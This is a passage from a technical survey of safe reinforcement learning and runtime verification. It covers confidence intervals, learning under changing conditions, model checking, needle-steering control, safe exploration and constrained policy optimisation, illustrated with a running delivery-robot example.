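After 10,000 trips the upper bound is again 0.121, but this interval is valid after every trip, not just at ten chosen points. In practice, Howard and colleagues recommend other versions that are narrower but harder to write down. One of them stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

With either repair, the robot can keep the overlap of all its intervals and replan at any time. The chance of a wrong set is 5% for the whole series of updates, and if the set is right, every policy the robot adopts is within its risk limit.

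Confidence sequences can also reduce the number of samples needed. Kueffner and colleagues estimated the chance of reaching a goal in standard verification problems and counted the samples each method needed for a given precision. Compared with the best method for each problem, an earlier method that split the error probability by repeated halving needed about 50 times as many samples on average, while their best new method needed about 1.3 times as many. The new method directly tests which values of the next step's expected result fit the data, instead of estimating each transition probability separately. The models were of moderate size. The sampling deliberately visited unsafe states, so these results apply to learning in a simulator or on a test track.

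### Two algorithms that learn intervals

Baier and colleagues looked for good policies when samples are scarce. Their agent knows which outcomes each action can have but not their probabilities, so it starts with very wide intervals for them. In each episode, it makes a batch of runs, narrows the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, and computes the best policy for the worst and best models in the set.

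Learning algorithms usually try the action with the highest upper bound, to find out whether it is that good. Baier and colleagues instead try the action with the highest lower bound 90% of the time and a random action otherwise, so the agent mostly repeats what has already worked and becomes more certain about it.

They tested this on a small racetrack where a car earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it hits a wall, so the expected reward is the chance of finishing without a crash. The best possible chance was 0.49. After 50 episodes, the usual method could only place its policy's chance of success between 0.29 and 0.75. The cautious method narrowed this to between 0.33 and 0.53. It learned less about the rest of the track, so its estimate of what the best policy might achieve hardly improved. It also did poorly in problems where some actions have only one possible outcome, because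 such actions look attractive before the agent has tried much else.

Another change was to drop unpromising actions permanently. In a test with 100 biased coins, the stricter version sometimes dropped the best coin, which had a success rate of 0.75, but even in the worst case the best remaining coin had a rate of 0.739. Repeated planning against intervals was manageable but slow in the Python prototype, taking about half an hour for 50 episodes on a larger track with 12,913 states.

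The algorithm has no safety threshold, and its random actions could be dangerous on a real robot. Kueffner and colleagues also list it among the methods that reuse the full error probability at every update. This objection matters less if the designers fix the number of episodes in advance and rely only on the last intervals. Even then, the number of times the agent tries an action depends on what it saw earlier.

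Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, wanted intervals that can recover from a mistake. Each interval has a lower and an upper strength, which state how many samples it is worth. When N new samples include k cases of an outcome, each end of the interval moves to

(strength × old value + k)/(strength + N)

The algorithm uses the upper strength when the data agree with the old intervals and the lower strength when they conflict, so surprising data count for more. The new interval doesn't have to lie inside the old one.

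Suppose the robot's interval for p runs from 0.02 to 0.04, with strengths of 50 and 100, and it then falls 15 times in 100 trips. The observed rate of 0.15 lies outside the interval, so the lower strength applies. The new upper end is (50 × 0.04 + 15)/150, or 0.113, and the new lower end is 0.107. The interval has moved most of the way towards the observed rate, but it is very narrow for only 100 trips, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0.014 to 0.286. If p really is 0.15, a robot that plans with 0.113 as the upper end takes the shortcut 44% of the time and has a risk of 0.066. Baier and colleagues call these intervals potentially unsafe, which matters to a designer with a firm threshold.

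The new method was the first of four to find the best policy in every test environment, which included a slippery grid and an aircraft collision problem. In a chain of 30 states, unlucky early data led three of the methods to poor policies. The new method and one based on Hoeffding's inequality recovered after about 100 runs, while UCRL2, an established learning algorithm, took about 100,000. Planning with single best estimates often overestimated how well the policy would perform. The interval methods generally gave cautious estimates, with some exceptions.

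### When the world changes

All the confidence statements so far assume that p stays the same. Suppose the robot has made 10,000 shortcut trips at p = 0.02 when someone waxes the floor and p rises to 0.10. After another 500 trips with 50 falls, the overall estimate is only 0.024 because most of the data come from before the change. The robot therefore still takes the shortcut every time, although the actual risk is twice its limit.

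Keeping only the overlap of all the intervals makes the problem worse, as it did for the vehicle in the rain. The robot gets a warning only when the intervals stop overlapping.

It can instead use a sliding window, which counts only the most recent trips. *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (2025) uses windows to track changing transition probabilities when an agent can attend to only some of several processes at a time, and gives each process its own window length. Suilen and colleagues get a similar effect by capping the weight of the old interval at a fixed number of samples. They tested this by swapping the probabilities of two actions after 100 to 100,000 runs. Their method was the only one that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the guarantee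 for those intervals does not hold once the probabilities change.

A change detector watches for a jump and discards the old data when it finds one. It can't do so immediately, because a few falls in a row may just be bad luck. Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is about ln(A)/D trips. Here A is the average number of trips between false alarms, and D measures how much one trip helps to tell the two conditions apart. For a jump from 0.02 to 0.10,

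D = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.084

With one false alarm every 10,000 trips, the delay is about 110 trips, or 11 falls.

The table compares these options for the waxed floor. It uses the ordinary interval widths with δ = 0.05 and assumes that falls occur at exactly their average rate.

| Method | What the designers must assume | Expected reward on the dry floor | Shortcut trips on the waxed floor before the robot is within its limit |
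|---|---|---|---|
| Use all data | p never changes | 10 | About 337,000 |
| Keep the overlap of all intervals | p never changes | 10 | About 4,500, if it responds when the overlap becomes empty |
| Window of 1,000 trips | p changes little within a window | 8.8 | About 460 |
| Best possible detector | Both values of p are known | 10 | About 110 |
| Always plan for p up to 0.10 | p never exceeds 0.10 | 7 | 0 |

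Only the last method keeps the robot within its limit from the first trip on the waxed floor, but the robot earns 3 fewer units of reward on every dry trip. The worst-case recursion lets the opponent choose a new row at every step, so the guarantee holds even if the true row changes, as long as it stays inside the set. A detector makes sense if changes are rare and a few falls are tolerable. After an alarm, a robot that assumes nothing about the new floor must allow for p = 1, which limits it to one shortcut in 20 trips.

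### Assuming a limit on drift

Designers can get a guarantee from a window if they assume a limit on how fast p changes. Let v be the largest possible change per trip. The average value of p over the last W trips then differs from its present value by about vW/2 at most. The upper bound on p becomes

estimate + √(ln(2/δ)/(2W)) + vW/2

A longer window reduces the statistical error in the middle term but increases the last term because it includes older data. If p can change by at most one percentage point per 1,000 trips, the best window is about 2,600 trips, and the margin is 0.040. This margin never gets smaller, however long the robot operates. The interval is also valid for only one update at a time. The robot can split δ over a planned number of updates, but in an endless run some window is certain to produce a wrong interval eventually.

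Learning theorists usually limit the total change over the whole run instead of the speed of change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this total the variation budget. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) defines it as V, the sum over time of the largest L1 change in any row of the transition kernel. The paper's bound on regret, the reward lost compared with always using the best policy for the current conditions, grows roughly as T^(2/3) V^(1/3) over T episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero if V grows more slowly than T. Even for simpler problems without states, *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that no useful worst-case bound exists if the world can change without limit.

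The agent can be unsafe for long periods even when V is small. The waxed floor adds only 0.16 to V, but the robot can still exceed its risk limit for hundreds of trips. *Bandits in Flux* also aims for a total constraint violation that grows more slowly than T, but this allows the total to grow forever. A total that grows as T^(2/3) could be around 460 after 10,000 trips. That may be acceptable for an energy limit, but for a limit on falls, the designers would need to know how large the violation can be on each trip.

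Theorems for constrained MDPs differ in which quantities can change. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) measures how far the average rewards and costs in each episode are from fixed reference values, and adds up these distances. A lasting change makes this sum large. If the expected cost of an action rises by 0.08 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there, the sum is at least 400, whereas the variation budget counts the change once, as 0.08. The measure therefore suits occasional disturbances better than lasting changes, such as a floor that stays waxed. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), the safety thresholds themselves are uncertain and can vary over time. The algorithm is designed to keep both the lost reward and the total violation small over a fixed number of episodes.

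Other recent work relies on experiments, such as that of Coursey and colleagues, who require safety only on average. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an agent may temporarily break its constraints if the world changes faster than it can adapt. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) turns this into a rule in a system called LILAC+. The agent estimates how fast it can adapt and acts more cautiously when staying safe would require it to adapt faster than that. It also adjusts its constraints to the conditions it predicts and to its remaining safety budget. Under the strongest changes tested, LILAC+ had fewer violations than an agent with fixed constraints, which had far fewer than an agent with none. Its predictions can help only if something signals the change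 in advance, as a cleaning schedule would.

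## Verifying again while the system runs: from about 2010

Engineers traditionally verify a design once, before deployment, so a model update can invalidate the result. From about 2010, software researchers worked on repeating the verification during operation, each time with the latest model.

*Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems* (Calinescu and Kwiatkowska, 2009) describes a framework for IT systems that must adapt to changes in workload. The framework uses the model checker PRISM to analyse Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of actions. *Self-adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) argues more generally that critical software that reconfigures itself when its environment changes should continually verify its reconfiguration decisions. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi also want such software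 to adapt with little or no human help, in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*.

The basic loop has four steps:

1. A monitor measures the environment and estimates the model's parameters.
2. The software puts the new values into the model.
3. A model checker calculates whether the current policy still meets the requirement.
4. If it doesn't, the software synthesises a new policy and switches to it.

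Suppose the delivery robot always takes the shortcut because its estimate of p is 0.02. New data raise the estimate to 0.06. The checker computes a safety probability of 0.94, which is below the threshold, so the software synthesises a policy that takes the shortcut five times in six. The robot's expected reward drops from 10 to 9.

Ujma (2015), in *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime*, skips the third step and synthesises a new controller whenever the monitored parameters change. The model is a game between the controller and a hostile environment, so the controller has to meet its requirement whatever the environment does. Ujma tried this on an application that fetches share prices from one of several online providers. A script queries every provider once a second and averages the results over five minutes. PRISM then picks the provider with the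 lowest expected waiting time.

Averaging keeps the application from reacting to every brief delay, but it also slows the response to real changes. One minute after a provider's failure rate jumps, four-fifths of the data still come from before the jump. The lag does little harm when fetching share prices, but it would be a problem for the robot on the waxed floor.

### Making the check faster

A new controller is useful only if it is ready while its model is still current. Ujma describes an earlier method that does most of the computation before the run, by deriving a formula for the safety probability with the unknown parameters left as symbols. If the robot makes 20 trips and takes the shortcut with probability x on each, the formula is (1 − xp)²⁰. With x = 0.025, the safety probability is 0.951 at p = 0.10 and 0.942 at p = 0.12, so the robot can check an update by inserting the new value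 of p. According to Ujma, this method had worked only on models with up to about a thousand states.

Incremental verification reuses results from the previous check. One version divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another. When a probability changes, the checker recalculates only the affected groups. This doesn't work if the update adds or removes transitions.

Ujma's own method handles such structural changes. A PRISM model is a list of commands, each with a condition that determines where it applies. After an update, the software finds the states where a condition has become true or false, rebuilds the model from those states and keeps the rest. In a model of a network protocol with about 3.4 million states, extending a deadline by one unit added only 601 states. The average time to build both the old and new models fell from 15.4 to 8.4 seconds. That time includes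 one full build, so the update itself took only a second or two.

The gains were smaller on models with a regular structure, which PRISM can store in a compressed form. On two of these, the incremental method overtook PRISM's fastest engine only after two or three updates. The method speeds up only the construction of the model, so PRISM still has to calculate the probabilities.

Ujma speeds up that calculation by simulating random runs and keeping lower and upper bounds on the result. These bounds often converge after the runs have visited only a small part of the model. In the share-price application, this made synthesis about a thousand times faster.

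### Policies prepared in advance

In *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information*, Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues (2020) do all the synthesis before the run. In their first example, a robot has to keep meeting a person who may be in any of three rooms, without ever running out of power. A full battery lasts for a visit to one room and the journey back to the charger. Before the run, the designers compute one strategy for each room the person might be in. During the run, the robot updates the probability that the person is in each room and switches to the strategy with the lowest expected search time.

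Switching at the wrong moment could break the guarantee even though each strategy is safe by itself. If the robot switched strategies halfway to a room, it might not have enough power to reach another one and return. It therefore switches only in states from which the new strategy is certain to satisfy the whole specification. It must also have achieved its recurring goals under the current strategy, which in this case means meeting the person, because a robot that kept switching on the way might never arrive.

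The stored strategies are rarely optimal, but their expected search time can be bounded in advance for many combinations of probabilities. When the rooms had probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the chosen strategy had an expected search time of at most 10.4, compared with 9.5 for the best possible strategy. At 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, none of the three stored strategies had a useful bound, and the best of them had an expected search time of 13.6, compared with 11.1 for the best possible strategy.

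In this work, new information changes only the cost of a strategy, and every stored strategy remains safe wherever the person is. If the robot learned that its battery drains faster than expected, any of these strategies could be unsafe.

The delivery robot could extend the idea to safety by storing policies for several upper limits on p. For limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, it would take the shortcut with probability 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If p is then updated to 0.06, the robot has to use the policy for 0.10, which earns 7 instead of the 9 it could earn with a policy computed for 0.06. Storing more policies would reduce this loss.

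### Staying safe during the calculation

Bharadwaj and colleagues' second example was a controller for air-taxi landing sites, and each strategy took 213 seconds to compute. Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip a minute and has to wait that long for a new policy after p rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If it keeps using the old policy, it makes three more trips by the shortcut, with a 27% chance of at least one fall. Faster verification shortens the wait but can't eliminate it.

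The robot therefore needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. It can wait, or take the detour if the update hasn't affected that route. A vehicle that can't stop immediately can follow a stored backup plan if the plan is still safe under the new model.

Ujma's permissive controllers help an application handle brief failures. For example, if a share-price provider stops responding for a few seconds, the application can immediately use another provider that the controller allows. But a model update can make the allowed actions unsafe, as with the permissive policies of Junges and colleagues.

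The model may also change again before the calculation ends. The software should then check the new policy against the latest model before adopting it.

### Steering a needle through unknown tissue

*Online Strategy Synthesis for Safe and Optimized Control of Steerable Needles* (Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical needle controller that combines monitoring, synthesis and a physical retreat. The needle is flexible and has a slanted tip, so it follows an arc when pushed, and rotating it changes the direction of the arc. The exact path depends on the stiffness of the patient's tissue, which doctors can't fully measure in advance. *A provably safe controller for the needle-steering problem using online strategy synthesis* (Lehmann, Rogalla and colleagues, 2025) adds a detailed algorithm, proofs and new simulations.

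The controller divides the tissue into four kinds of region:

- **Safe regions** are tissue the needle may pass through.
- **The target region** is where the tip should end up.
- **Critical regions** are organs and hardened tissue that the needle must not pierce.
- **Detection regions** surround the critical regions. Here the tissue deforms before it ruptures, and a sensor on the tip measures the rising force.

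The detection region is about 5 to 6 mm deep. When the needle moves at 5 mm per second, the sensors take a reading every 0.03 mm, so the controller should have time to stop it. The 2021 version also has unknown regions, which the planner treats as safe until a measurement shows otherwise.

The synthesis tool Uppaal Stratego searches for sequences of pushes and rotations that reach the target. It represents each known critical region as one or more spheres. At every step, the tip must be further from the centre of each sphere than the sphere's radius plus an allowance for deviation. The tool discards any path that fails this check, and the controller picks one of the remaining plans at random. Lehmann and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the plans be ranked, for example by penalising unnecessary rotations, but the later algorithm doesn't do this.

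While the needle moves, the controller regularly compares the measurements with the plan.

| What the controller finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The tip has reached the target | Stops |
| The force has risen too far | Stops, adds a critical region to the model, pulls back 30 mm and plans again |
| The tip is too far from the planned path | Stops, pushes the needle 20 mm to measure its new arc and plans again |
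| No safe plan exists from the present position | Pulls back 30 mm and plans again, or gives up if the needle is back at its starting position |

The push to measure a new arc looks like a weak point. It is more than three times as long as the detection region is deep, and the published algorithm doesn't show the force check that a controller for real patients would need during the push.

### What the needle simulations measured

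The 2021 paper reports 580 simulated runs with different numbers and sizes of obstacles. The needle reached its target in 88% of runs based on randomly generated paths and in 68% of those based on paths measured with a real needle. The other runs ended back at the starting position or exceeded the two-minute limit. Finding a plan took about 2.4 seconds on average and at most 7 seconds.

In 2025, Lehmann and colleagues simulated two tasks, an injection near the spine and a path through a tunnel of 48 obstacles. They varied the share of obstacles the controller knew at the start from 0% to 100%, with 30 runs at each of six levels.

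In one tunnel run, the controller's model initially included 20% of the obstacles, and the controller found 328 plans. After the needle met an unknown obstacle and pulled back, only 22 plans remained. The needle met another obstacle while following the next plan, and the controller found no new plan until the needle had pulled back further. It then found ten, but the one it chose led to a third obstacle. After three more failed searches, it found a single plan, which reached the target. The run took 137 seconds and seven pullbacks.

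The controller's caution also kept it from some targets that it could have reached safely. It can't detect the shape of a new obstacle, so it adds a sphere of a fixed size, and several such spheres can overlap and block a safe path. This happened in 60 of the 180 tunnel runs but only 4 of the 180 spinal runs.

The controller's tolerance for deviations also mattered. In a separate test with all obstacles known, the needle reached the target within five minutes in all 30 runs with a tolerance of 0.47 mm, but in only 4 with a tolerance of 0.41 mm, because the controller kept rejecting plans over small differences. The main simulations used a tolerance of 2 mm, and none of the 18 runs that the paper describes in detail exceeded it. The main simulations therefore tested the response to obstacles much more than the response to a wrong arc.

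### Why the needle's guarantee is local

A plan that passes the check is safe with respect to the obstacles and the arc in the current model. Lehmann and colleagues call this local safety. A locally safe plan can still be unsafe to follow to the end, because an organ missing from the model may lie across the needle's path.

The safety of the whole run depends on the detection regions. If every critical region has one, and the controller always notices the rising force in time, the needle stops before it pierces anything, however wrong the plan is. Lehmann and colleagues prove that the needle never enters a critical region, but the proof requires four conditions:

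- The sensors must detect the rising force before the tissue ruptures.
- The spheres and the allowance for deviation must be large enough.
- The measured arc must be accurate.
- The tissue must not change suddenly while the controller computes a new plan.

The guarantee doesn't include a probability, so a doctor can't use it to judge how likely these conditions are to hold in a patient. Some parameters came from experiments with a real needle in gelatin, but the 2025 simulations used a virtual needle and virtual obstacles. The model also assumes that pulling the needle back and pushing it through the same tissue again doesn't affect its path.

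A safe procedure may never end. In 2021, Lehmann and colleagues stated without proof that their method always terminates for needle steering, but they later found exceptions. If the needle keeps returning to an earlier position and its arc is different each time, the controller may plan forever. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent this.

### Candidate models that each have a proof

The needle controller treats unexplored tissue as safe and relies on a margin around each hazard. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) instead start with several models of how the world might behave and require every action to be safe in all of them.

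Each model contains differential equations for the physical motion and a control programme that limits the agent's actions. It also comes with a safety requirement and a proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the programme meets the requirement if the equations are correct.

A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof and produces a new model with a new proof. For example, the proof for a car may require the distance to an obstacle to exceed the stopping distance, v²/(2B). If engineers measure the braking deceleration B, the update puts the measured value into both the model and the proof. Other updates add a disturbance to the motion or make a stationary obstacle move, and change the control programme to match. Such updates take a lot of computation, so Fulton and Platzer recommend making them before the run to build up a set of candidate models.

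During the run, the learning algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It removes every candidate that the last observation contradicts.
2. It finds the actions that are safe in all the remaining candidates.
3. It chooses one of these actions, usually to gain reward.
4. It observes the result and updates what it has learned about rewards.

If one candidate model is accurate, the agent never enters an unsafe state. Observations can't contradict the accurate model, so the algorithm never removes it. Every action the algorithm permits is therefore safe in that model, and so in reality.

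The theorem assumes that some action is always safe in every remaining candidate. This assumption can fail if the candidates disagree too much. For example, if one candidate contains an obstacle just ahead of a car and another contains a lorry close behind it, driving on may be unsafe in the first and braking in the second.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that keeps its distance from the car in front. An unknown factor changed the effect of its acceleration commands, and the set of candidates included the correct value. The car didn't crash in 1,000 training episodes. With an earlier method that used a single model, it crashed 204 times and earned less reward. Fulton and Platzer translated the safety checks into Python by hand, so the formal proofs don't cover the code that ran in the simulation.

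The method works best when each model rules out some outcomes. A single trip cannot rule out a fall probability of either 0.02 or 0.10, because the robot may fall or arrive under both. For such models, designers need the statistical sets from the previous section.

### A case with three candidates

Suppose a vehicle is 14 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. The candidate values for its braking deceleration are 4, 5 and 6 m/s². At 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it can still either keep its speed for the next 0.1 seconds or brake now.

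Keeping a constant speed would provide no information about the vehicle's brakes. One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm favours safe actions for which the candidate models predict different outcomes, so it would tend to choose a short test of the brakes.

| Candidate (m/s²) | Predicted speed after braking for 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop from 9.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.6 m/s | 11.3 m |
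| 5 | 9.5 m/s | 9.0 m |
| 6 | 9.4 m/s | 7.5 m |

The vehicle measures 9.5 m/s, so the algorithm removes the first and third candidates. (The speedometer must be accurate enough to tell them apart. If measurement errors are possible, each model has to allow for them, or the algorithm may remove the correct one.)

The vehicle is now about 13 m from the wall. With just the second candidate, it can hold its speed for four more steps of 0.1 seconds before it has to brake, compared with only one step with all three candidates.

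### When no candidate is true

Now suppose the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s². After the test, the speed is 9.65 m/s, which rules out all three candidate models. The published algorithm has no special rule for this case. It permits every action that is safe in all the remaining models, so when none remain, it permits every action, including driving faster. Designers have to add a rule, such as braking as hard as possible whenever no models remain.

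Even under that rule, the vehicle brakes too late here. At 3.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 14.3 m, so a vehicle that starts braking 14 m from the wall hits it at about 1.4 m/s. If it had tested its brakes at 20 m, it would have had room to stop. It is therefore worth giving up some reward to test early, especially when designers are unsure that their list of candidates is complete.

A false model that fits the early observations is more dangerous than an empty set. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s² in a short test but only 3.5 m/s² during a long stop. The vehicle keeps the second candidate, drives on for four more steps and then brakes. It hits the wall at about 5 m/s, and no measurement reveals the error until the final stop.

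A removed candidate can also become true later, as when rain weakens the vehicle's braking. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when the agent moves from one subtask to the next, for example from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing. This is safe if the agent always finishes a subtask in a state from which it can safely start the next one under every model. Rain can begin during a subtask, so a vehicle that may encounter it must keep the 4 m/s² model in the set even after a dry-road test has contradicted it.

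## Learning the model without breaking the constraint: work from 2012

When an agent learns its model while it operates, its actions determine which data it collects. The delivery robot learns nothing about the shortcut by taking the detour, but it risks falling each time it tests the shortcut. Safe exploration means collecting enough data to find a good policy without exceeding the safety limit.

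### Exploring only where the agent can return from

Most exploration algorithms of the 2000s assumed that an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that this assumption, called ergodicity, fails for most physical systems. A helicopter can't take off again after a crash, so an algorithm that explores wherever data is scarce may soon destroy it.

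The method therefore allows only exploration policies that leave the agent able to return. Suppose the designers recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy counts as safe if a single return policy would then bring the agent home with at least a set probability, averaged over all the models the agent considers possible. This minimum probability serves as the safety threshold.

Several simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe actions isn't enough, because an action can be safe once and dangerous if the agent repeats it. Requiring every possible model to contain a way back isn't enough either, because the way back may be on the left in one model and on the right in another, and the agent wouldn't know which way to go.

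Planning with the average model fails too. Suppose the door behind the robot is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt to go back through it has a 50% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get back eventually. The actual chance that it never gets back is 50%.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It relies on the average model but subtracts a penalty at each step:

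penalty(s,a) = Σ E[max(0, p(s′) − P(s′))], summed over the next states s′

Here P(s′) is the probability of s′ in one possible model, p(s′) is its average over all the models, and E also averages over the models. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the calculated chance of return from 1 to 0. The real chance is 0.5, so the condition is safe but very cautious in this example.

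The planner first finds the best return policy and its chance of success from every state. It then uses these chances as the constraint in a constrained MDP, which it solves to find the most informative exploration policy. After each step, it updates its model and plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated Mars rover, using height data from orbit for a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

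| Required chance of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest constraint in the table more than doubled how much it learned. A constraint of 0.98 based on the average model alone did as badly as no constraint.

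The guarantee covers each plan but not the whole expedition. In the published pseudocode, each time the rover replans, its current position becomes its new home and the full risk allowance applies again. Risk can therefore build up over many steps, as it did for the robot that made twenty trips.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, for MDPs in which actions have no random effects. The agent starts from a few states known to be safe. It then uses a Gaussian process, which estimates unknown values and their uncertainty from nearby measurements, to decide which further actions are safe enough to try.

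### Why training can exceed a limit that the final policy meets

These methods list every state, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds. Researchers usually train a neural network to control such a robot, and adjust it slightly after each batch of runs. A common way to include a safety limit d is to adjust the price of risk, λ, at the same time:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

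The learning rate α sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the method needs violations to find the right penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0, α = 140 and p = 0.10, and always picks the best route for the current λ. It takes the shortcut, whose risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 7. After nine such rounds λ passes 60, and the robot switches to the detour, which is now the better choice. λ then falls back to 56, and the robot returns to the shortcut. From then on it alternates between the two routes. The average risk over these later rounds is exactly 0.05, but every second round has twice the allowed risk.

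Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, saw a similar delay in a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay inside a safe area. Its safety cost stayed near the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. The cost then jumped because the penalty weight needed to enforce the limit had risen faster than the algorithm could adjust it. Starting with a very high weight kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed weights were no easier to choose. With a weight of 1 the four-legged robot's safety cost was extremely high, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

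Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates the weight on cost from scratch at every update. It uses the latest runs to predict how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. Among policies close to the present one, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. If it finds none, it ignores reward and takes the step that should reduce the cost fastest.

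The predictions are only accurate for small changes, so a step can still end up over the limit. Let κ be the largest allowed distance between the old and new policies, measured by their average KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Let m be the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected future cost in any state. If the algorithm solves its update exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

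d + m γ √(2κ)/(1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 × m. Even if m is only 0.01, the bound allows a cost 14 above the limit. The bound shows that smaller steps reduce the worst-case violation, but few designers could use it as a safety guarantee.

In practice CPO did much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues tracked the cost throughout training for a moving point, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. CPO's average cost went almost directly to the limit and stayed close to it. The curves average over five or ten training runs, so some runs may have been above the limit when the average was on it. To provide a margin, most tests also added the estimated chance that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state to the cost.

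### One episode with an optimistic plan and a pessimistic check

Algorithms with a guarantee for each training episode keep a confidence set of models. They use it to estimate reward optimistically, so that the agent tries promising actions, and cost pessimistically, so that it doesn't try them too often. The version below is from *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

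Suppose the robot has taken the shortcut 1,000 times and fallen 100 times, and its designers know that the detour is completely safe. One episode then goes as follows.

1. The robot updates its confidence set. The interval for p runs from 0.057 to 0.143.
2. It plans optimistically, using the lowest plausible costs and the highest plausible rewards. At p = 0.057, the best plan within the limit takes the shortcut with probability 0.88.
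3. It checks this plan pessimistically. At p = 0.143, the plan has a risk of 0.125, which is too high.
4. It mixes in the safe policy. If u is the plan's pessimistic cost, g the safe policy's cost and d the limit, it chooses the safe policy with probability (u − d)/(u − g), which is 0.60 here.
5. It makes this choice at random, follows the chosen policy for the whole episode and records the result.

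The robot now takes the shortcut with probability 0.40 × 0.88, or about 0.35, and its risk is at most 0.05 for every p in the interval. If the plan had passed the pessimistic check, it would have needed no mixing. If no plan met the limit even under optimistic costs, the robot would use the safe policy for the whole episode.

With a single uncertain route, the result is the same as planning for p = 0.143 from the start. Optimism matters when there are several, because a robot that judged ten untried routes only by their worst case might never find out that one of them is both fast and safe.

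Mixing also allows the robot to start without any data. The untested policy's pessimistic cost is then 1, so the robot uses the safe policy 95% of the time and the untested one 5% of the time. Even if the untested policy always led to a fall, the total risk would be 0.05. But this guarantee averages over the coin toss, and once the coin has selected the untested policy, the robot may be almost certain to fall.

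### Regret and violations that cancel out

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, measure learning over K episodes with two sums. Let V(π_k) and C(π_k) be the expected reward and cost of the policy in episode k, and V* the highest expected reward of any policy within the limit. Regret is the total reward lost through not knowing the best policy at the start:

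regret = Σ [V* − V(π_k)]

Cumulative violation is the total cost above the limit:

violation = max(0, Σ [C(π_k) − d])

This second formula adds up the differences from the limit over all episodes before setting a negative total to zero, so a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. For example, the robot might alternate between always using the shortcut and always using the detour over 100 single-trip episodes, as under the changing penalty. Fifty episodes exceed the limit by 0.05 and fifty are below it by 0.05, so the violation is zero. The regret is also zero, because the rewards of 10 and 4 average 7, which is the best a safe policy can earn. Both measures therefore count this as perfect learning, even though half the episodes had twice the allowed risk.

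A stricter measure removes the negative values first:

strict violation = Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d)

For the alternating robot, this measure is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. Liu and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta with introducing it. The measure still adds up expected costs, so designers who care about actual falls have to count them separately.

### How many episodes learning takes

Liu and colleagues calculate how many training episodes are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

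| Expected cost of the returned policy | Order of the number of episodes |
|---|---|
| At most d + ε | SAH³/ε² |
| At most d | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, so an episode's total is at most H.
- ε is how far the policy's expected reward may fall short of the best. In the first row, it is also how far the cost may exceed the limit.
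- ζ is the slack of the safest policy, which is d minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

Ruling out even a small excess multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ², which is 100/0.25 = 400 when H = 10 and ζ = 0.5. With 20 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.5 as well, the first formula gives 320,000 episodes and the second gives 128 million. Both figures leave out constants, which could make them much larger.

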